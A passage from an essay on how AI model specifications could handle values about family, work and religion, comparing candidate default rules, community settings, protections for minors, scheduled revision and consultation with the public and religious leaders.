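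A right to object can partly replace consent. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* argues that consequential decisions must be open to challenge through procedures people recognise as legitimate. For a chatbot's values, this would mean that people could contest a specification or a law and get an answer, if possible before the change is made. A member of a small religious community could then object to how a model treats their faith without first needing majority support.

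Later approval of a value change is even weaker evidence that the change was legitimate when a whole society has changed than when one person has. Values change partly because new generations replace older ones, so most people who approve of a norm in 2070 will not be the people who objected to it in 2030. An oppressive society can also raise children who approve of it, and their approval shows only that the change lasted.

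No user has the information needed to recognize how a model is influencing people's values. If a model slightly favors careers over family, the pattern may be visible only across thousands of conversations, so a society can notice it only if someone tests the models and publishes the results.

A society may be better able than a single person to scrutinize changes in its own values. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he no longer holds the views that would have led him to object. A changing society usually still has members who are unconvinced and can object, unless the same few chatbots have persuaded them too.

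A society may be able to return to an old practice that no member can revive alone. If most families stop arranging marriages, a woman who would like her parents to find her a husband will have few families to choose from, even though nobody has forbidden the custom. Communities that continue an older practice, or try a new one, therefore keep options open for outsiders too.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could cover societies by replacing one person's scores with the combined preferences of a group. But the strictest rule would then require unanimity, which would have let slaveholders veto abolition. Even if each person in a village of 100 independently had a 99% chance of being no worse off by their present values, the chance that nobody would be worse off is only about 37%. Averaging the scores removes the veto but lets a majority outweigh a minority's objections, so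 choosing between unanimity and averaging is a political decision.

Safeguards could instead become stricter as an AI system gains more influence over what people want. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues for this approach to reflective endorsement, disclosure, contestability and reversibility, and Kanwal and Tran also want requirements to increase with influence. On this standard, a company whose chatbot advises hundreds of millions of people, or a ministry that sets the values for every chatbot in a country, would have to meet stricter requirements than a village preacher, even if the preacher is more persuasive in any one conversation.

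## What a model specification could say about family, work and religion

Developers explain a specification largely through examples of good and bad answers, so the easiest way to compare the three views is by how a model following each one would answer the young woman deciding between the marriage and the job abroad.

### Three answers to the young woman

A preservation rule that applied Chesterton's advice as a default might produce this:

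> Before you decide, it would help to know what your parents hope this marriage will give you. A match the family supports often brings help with children, money in a bad year and relatives who step in when a couple quarrel. Have you asked them why they chose him? You are free to refuse. If you have already thought this through, I can skip it.

She would have to read an argument she has probably heard at home, and the answer doesn't mention the job. Her parents lose little, though they may dislike the last sentence. Society is worse off because every such conversation includes an argument for the custom, while the women it harms have to bring up the harm themselves. A rule that required the model to promote marriage would be worse for her, because the model would have to advise her to accept.

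A neutrality rule might produce this:

> Either choice could be a good one. Accepting the match would keep you close to your family, but you would probably lose this job and might come to resent that. Going abroad would give you an income and experience of your own, but it could cause tension at home, and you may lose the chance of this match. You could also ask for more time. Shall I say more about either option, explain what your religion teaches about a parent's role, or help you plan the conversation?

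This may not bring her any closer to a decision. She already knows her parents' side, and they could reasonably feel that the chatbot had worked against them. If this happened in many families, parents might lose influence over their children's marriages even though no one had argued that they should.

An openness rule would bring in people who have disagreed with the custom or changed their minds:

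> People of your faith disagree about how much say parents should have. It might help to hear from a woman who accepted a match like this, one who refused, and one who went abroad and later came home to marry. Marriage and life abroad can each change what you care about, so how you feel today is only a partial guide. Could you keep both options open for a while by asking for a later start date or a longer engagement?

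She came for help with a decision and did not ask about disputes within her religion. The advice to keep both options open also favours delay, which the man's family may take as a refusal. Her parents would find that a chatbot had brought religious dissent into their home. Society would hear more from minorities, but the developer would choose which ones.

If she had said that her parents were threatening her, all three answers would be wrong. A model should then tell her that nobody has the right to force her to marry, and tell her where she can get help.

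The answers differ mainly in what the model raises without being asked, and hardly at all on facts. A specification therefore has to define what the model should raise unprompted for each of family, work and religion.

### Family and duties to others

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec includes an example about big life decisions in which a user is no longer sure they like their boyfriend and asks whether to break up. In the approved reply, the assistant tells the user that only they can decide, then asks when their feelings changed and what was happening at the time. In the rejected reply, the assistant tells them that asking the question shows the relationship is over. OpenAI objects that this answers the question for the user.

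Supporters of all three views could reject that reply, so the example settles only an easy case. The example includes no children, shared home or relatives affected by the outcome. If a model followed this pattern, a father of three who asked whether to leave his wife would get a question about his own feelings.

The Spec does let a model speak up for a relationship without being asked. When a user talks about cutting off all their friends, the approved reply warns that this could leave them lonelier and suggests telling the friends how they feel. The reason given is the user's own welfare. But the father has a duty to his children even if he would be happier elsewhere. The Spec tells models to consider the likely preferences of third parties when interpreting instructions, but these examples do not show a model mentioning what a user may owe someone else.

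A candidate rule could fill that gap:

> If a decision would seriously affect someone who depends on the user, or someone the user says they owe something to, mention that person's interests once and let the user judge what they owe.

Under this rule, a model would mention the father's children. It would tell the young woman that she has a duty to her parents only if they depend on her or she speaks of such a duty herself. Devout parents may think this far too weak, since they believe a daughter owes them a say whether or not she mentions it. But to go further, a model would need information about which duties her family recognises and whether she accepts them.

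The rule works badly for a man who asks for help writing to tell his sister that he will stop paying for their mother's carer. Because the mother depends on him, the model mentions her needs. He has not told the model that his mother beat him throughout his childhood, and the reminder repeats a reproach he has heard from relatives for years. An exception for abusive relationships would not help, because he has not disclosed the abuse.

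A better version would have the model raise practical consequences instead of interests. It could write the letter and then ask who will pay the carer from next month, and whether the sister needs notice. That protects the mother about as well without implying that the user is a bad son.

### Religion, doubt and conversion

In one of the Spec's examples, a frustrated user tells the model that they don't want to hear about both sides. The model explains that it gives balanced answers by default, then agrees to use the user's perspective for the rest of the conversation. A religious user could likewise ask the model to answer from the perspective of their faith.

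Many religious questions need no such request. If someone asks whether their religion allows them to marry outside it, an accurate answer has to describe the religion's teaching. If they ask whether the religion is right to forbid such marriages, a model can describe the reasons believers and critics give.

Doubt is easy to mishandle. A model that sends every doubter to a cleric treats doubt as an illness, while one that starts explaining how to leave treats it as a decision. Many believers doubt for years and stay. A candidate rule could cover both doubt and conversion:

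> When a user asks what a religion teaches, answer from within that religion, and say whose teaching it is where members disagree. Don't recommend joining, staying or leaving unless the user asks for a recommendation. Describe what each choice would require of the user, and apply the same standard to each.

The founder of the Shia chatbot hyder.ai told Brown that it already tries to identify the relevant scholarly position where rulings differ, which is similar to the first part.

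The rule is harder to apply to a student who once told her assistant to answer everything as an observant member of her faith would. A year later she writes that she no longer believes and asks how to pray. If the assistant follows her old instruction literally, it will give her a guide to prayer that ignores her loss of belief. If it drops the instruction, it may discuss leaving the faith, which she did not ask about.

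The model could tell her what her tradition teaches about praying without belief, then add one sentence saying that she chose this religious perspective and can ask for another. Without that reminder, she could forget that the assistant's answers leave things out. A believer who chose the setting to protect herself in weak moments might object that the reminder is a temptation, but she can ignore a single sentence.

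### Work, ambition and overwork

In the Spec's main example about work, a user who is fed up with missing promotions plans to quit the next day and asks for a resignation letter. In the approved reply, the assistant recalls that the user's top priorities were a stable income and saving for a home. Before drafting the letter, it warns that quitting could delay the purchase and offers other options. In the rejected reply, it just provides the letter. The guideline behind the example is that a model should briefly note a conflict with the user's long-term goals and then respect their decision.

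This example favours keeping the job. Suppose another user has said that time with their children comes first, then asks for an email volunteering for a weekend project. By the same reasoning, the model should pause before writing it. But under the Spec, models should assume that users' long-term goals include learning and self-improvement, with no mention of rest or family. Audits have found that models put personal growth ahead of connection to others, so developers should test this second case too.

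Holding back the letter also seems heavy-handed. An adult has asked for a page of text for a lawful purpose, and the goal in the assistant's memory may be out of date. The model could write the letter and put its warning above it. A candidate rule would work the same way for more work and for less:

> Question a user's decision about work only if it conflicts with a goal they have stated or carries a serious risk to their health or livelihood. Question it once, and complete the task. Do this in the same way whether the user is taking on more work or less.

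An analyst at a firm where everyone stays until midnight might ask a model for a plan to get more done and mention in passing that he has not seen his daughter awake since Sunday. He has stated no goal about her, so under a strict reading of the rule, the model should say nothing about her and help him fit in more work. But if the model inferred a goal from his remark, it would risk imposing its own idea of a good father, since he may be working those hours to send his daughter to a school he never had the chance to attend.

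Supporters of openness would add that hardly anyone in such a firm says they want more rest, so a rule based on stated goals will not change the habit of overwork. The model could instead ask every user who wants a work plan which hours to keep free. This question does not single out parents, takes the analyst little time to answer, and gives him a chance to say that he wants his evenings back.

### Defaults, fixed rules and swapped questions

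Reasonable families would dispute parts of all three candidate rules, so the rules should be defaults that users can change. A few protections should be fixed. A model should never help anyone force another person to marry, or hide from users that they may refuse or where to find help if they are in danger.

OpenAI promises easy access to trustworthy safety information in its own consumer products. It encourages other developers to do the same but does not require it. A family-advice service that another company built on OpenAI's model could therefore offer weaker protection, unless some other rule prevented it.

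If a default is only a guideline, context alone can override it, so a model might stop mentioning a user's family because earlier conversations suggest that the user is ambitious. Defaults about family and religion would be safer if only an explicit instruction could override them, because a surname, a language or a city is weak evidence of what someone believes.

Developers can check whether a model applies these defaults evenly by also asking it about the reverse case. The Spec already has a simple test like this, where a model marks the same proof of Pythagoras' theorem from students called Mike and Maria and has to give both the same score. The reverse of the young woman's case might be a woman who already works abroad. Her colleagues want her to renew her contract, but she wants to go home and marry the man her parents suggested. If a model warns her that she may regret giving up her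 independence, it should be equally ready to warn the first woman that she may regret living far from her family.

A model should sometimes respond differently to opposite choices. For example, quitting a job with nothing else arranged ends someone's income, while accepting one does not. The developer should have to publish the fact that justifies each difference. "This group shuns people who leave" would count, but a general feeling that one way of life is safer would not.

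### Settings for countries and communities

One set of defaults will not suit everyone. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which describes a survey about the Model Spec, suggests that future work could define several sets, each reflecting different perspectives and values.

If developers set the defaults by country, minorities would get the majority's norms. A setting for each community would fit them better. It could stop a chatbot from giving a Hindu family in Norway advice that assumes Norwegian ideas about marriage. But if the setting also applied to a daughter who disagreed with her family, the chatbot would give her the advice she was trying to get away from.

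In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the philosopher Will Kymlicka defended many ways of protecting a group from pressure by the larger society, but generally opposed letting the group restrict its own members. A community setting in a chatbot could both protect a group from that pressure and restrict its members.

One solution is to let each adult choose a setting and leave it at any time. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin warned that such a right to leave can mean little in practice, because girls in some traditional communities get less education and marry young, and so have the fewest means of leaving. For a chatbot, the details would therefore matter:

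- the user chooses the setting, and the model does not infer it from a name or location;
- the user can change it without the developer notifying whoever pays for the account;
- information about the law and personal safety stays the same in every setting.

These conditions would not help a woman whose father reads her messages on a shared phone. The community also cannot rely on the setting to maintain a common norm if any member can privately switch it off.

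A community that wants a common outlook could build its own chatbot and be open about its religious position, but the Spec does not always require this openness. It says a model should not quietly apply instructions that would mislead users, unless the developer has marked those instructions as confidential. Within the limits of OpenAI's usage policies, a marriage-advice app could therefore follow a church's teaching without telling users. A specification could prevent this by barring developers from keeping a service's religious or moral outlook confidential. Users would still get the church's advice, but they would know its source.

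Telling users once, when they sign up, may not be enough. The sociologist Christopher Helland told Brown that trust grows with repeated use and can give a chatbot more power to shape how people encounter beliefs, even if the chatbot never claims religious authority.

### Stricter rules for minors

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. When a credible risk arises, a model should encourage teenagers to involve parents, guardians or other trusted adults, and it should refuse to help them conceal harm. OpenAI also lists areas that need extra care, including romantic roleplay, body image and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.

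Involving parents usually makes sense, but sometimes they are the source of the risk. If a 16-year-old writes that her parents have arranged her engagement and she is afraid to refuse, a model should direct her to a helpline, a teacher or another adult outside the family.

Religious doubt needs different treatment from unsafe behaviour because it is not a danger. If a 15-year-old has stopped believing and has not told his parents, a model can discuss his doubts without pressing him to disclose them.

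The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child protects both children's freedom of religion and parents' right to guide them in exercising it, in keeping with the child's developing capacities. A specification could set a stricter rule for minors, under which the model explains the family's religion and answers factual questions about other religions but doesn't encourage the child to convert or leave.

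### Scheduled revision

OpenAI's release notes list four revisions of the Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, about six weeks to eight months apart. In its account of how it writes the document, OpenAI says it usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models currently do. It also wants to be able to revise the Spec without making it "an unstable moving target".

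Fast revision suits safety problems, but it is riskier for rules on family, work and religion, whose effects may take decades to appear. A developer could review these rules on a fixed schedule, perhaps every two years, and publish the proposed text several months beforehand. This could address preservationists' reasonable fear of frequent small changes that few people notice, as well as the reasonable fear among supporters of openness that nobody will reconsider the rules. A rule could lapse unless the developer gave current reasons for keeping it.

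A known date would also attract organised lobbying. Churches and employers' associations can prepare a submission more easily than a young woman answering a job offer.

### Asking the public

OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person read 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people may disagree about the ideal answer, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained their rankings. Participants did not review the Spec itself.

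OpenAI then had a model rank the same replies according to the Spec, and participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lowest on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used the results to propose changes to the Spec, adopted some and rejected or postponed others. The September 2025 revision included some of the resulting improvements.

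The 80% figure is weaker support for the Spec than it appears. It measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the document, and OpenAI notes that a different model might interpret it differently. Participants had to be able to read English. OpenAI chose the prompts and did not ask participants whether they approved of the final proposals. An average across all subjects also cannot show whether devout families would accept the rules on marriage.

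OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions, and the company was less willing to change higher-authority rules. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules that users cannot override.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) trained one model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on, and another on principles the developer had written. The publicly guided model showed less social bias on nine measures and did about as well in language and mathematics. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model might refuse. This shows that public principles can guide training without an obvious loss of ability, though people outside the United States might choose different ones.

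An earlier consultation, the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, asked about AI more broadly. Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 demographically representative Americans submitted and ranked statements about making AI safe for the public. They wanted regulation and cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. OpenAI had agreed beforehand to consider the results and respond. That promise is worth copying because it lets participants see what a company did with their advice.

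### Asking religious leaders

AI companies have also sought advice from religious leaders. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes a first round of discussions with clergy and academics from over 15 religious or cross-cultural groups. Quartz reports that a two-day seminar on Claude's "moral formation" included Islamic, Jewish, Hindu, Confucian, Sikh, Taoist and African indigenous leaders, and that Christian leaders attended a separate meeting in March. OpenAI has met Sikh, Hindu, Jewish and Latter-day Saint representatives, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Has Added Several More Religions*.

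OpenAI and Anthropic describe their aims differently. In an October Associated Press story, *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*, Fauria (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as wanting ChatGPT to reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". Anthropic has said publicly that it does not want to align its models with any one tradition and hopes to learn how good character forms.

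Averaging different traditions' views makes little sense for many religious questions. If one tradition forbids divorce and another allows it, a compromise between them may describe neither. Paolo Carozza, a legal expert on Meta's Oversight Board, told Fauria that living traditions absorb ideas from others gradually and organically, whereas AI often mixes everything together and "makes sense of none of it".

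The anthropologist Webb Keane objects to treating religion as a rule book from which companies can extract moral principles. Keane told Fauria that this approach best fits scriptural religions such as Judaism, Christianity and Islam, and can distort others. The scholar Tomoko Masuzawa added that people who practised what is now called Buddhism or Hinduism did not see these as clearly bounded religions before European scholars arrived.

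These criticisms also apply to the candidate rule on religion, because it assumes that a religion has teachings and people with the authority to state them. If a family's religion is mainly festivals, offerings and visits to a shrine, a model would do better to describe what people do and with whom. A menu of faith settings would have the same problem, since some users would not find their practice on it.

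Other critics doubt that the meetings change much. CP24's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) reports that it is unclear how far companies act on what they hear. It also quotes the research engineer Dylan Baker, who worries that such conversations assume companies will build these systems. In Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, the ethicist Carissa Véliz questions whether it is worth working out if executives mean what they say.

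Some participants were more positive. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher of religion at the University of Notre Dame, attended one of Anthropic's meetings and told Fauria that the company's engagement with religion was rigorous. Her account is useful evidence about the discussion, but outsiders would need to see published changes to a specification, with reasons, to know what came of it.

### Who should decide

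Religious leaders are well suited to judge whether a model describes their tradition accurately. They are less suited to judge how it should answer someone who wants to leave, because they have an interest in that person staying. Developers should also consult people who have left and members with little say in the community, particularly women and young people.

Legislatures should set the few fixed protections, such as those against forced marriage, because courts can enforce them and voters can remove the legislators who wrote them. Adults should choose their own religious or moral settings. The developer would still have to write the defaults for everyone who doesn't choose, and most of the arguments will be about those defaults.

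A panel of citizens chosen by lot could review the defaults on family, work and religion at each scheduled revision, and the company could be required to respond to the panel's recommendations in writing. The panel would be more representative than the company's staff. Its majority could still favour defaults that a small community finds offensive, so members of that community would need to be able to change those defaults for themselves.
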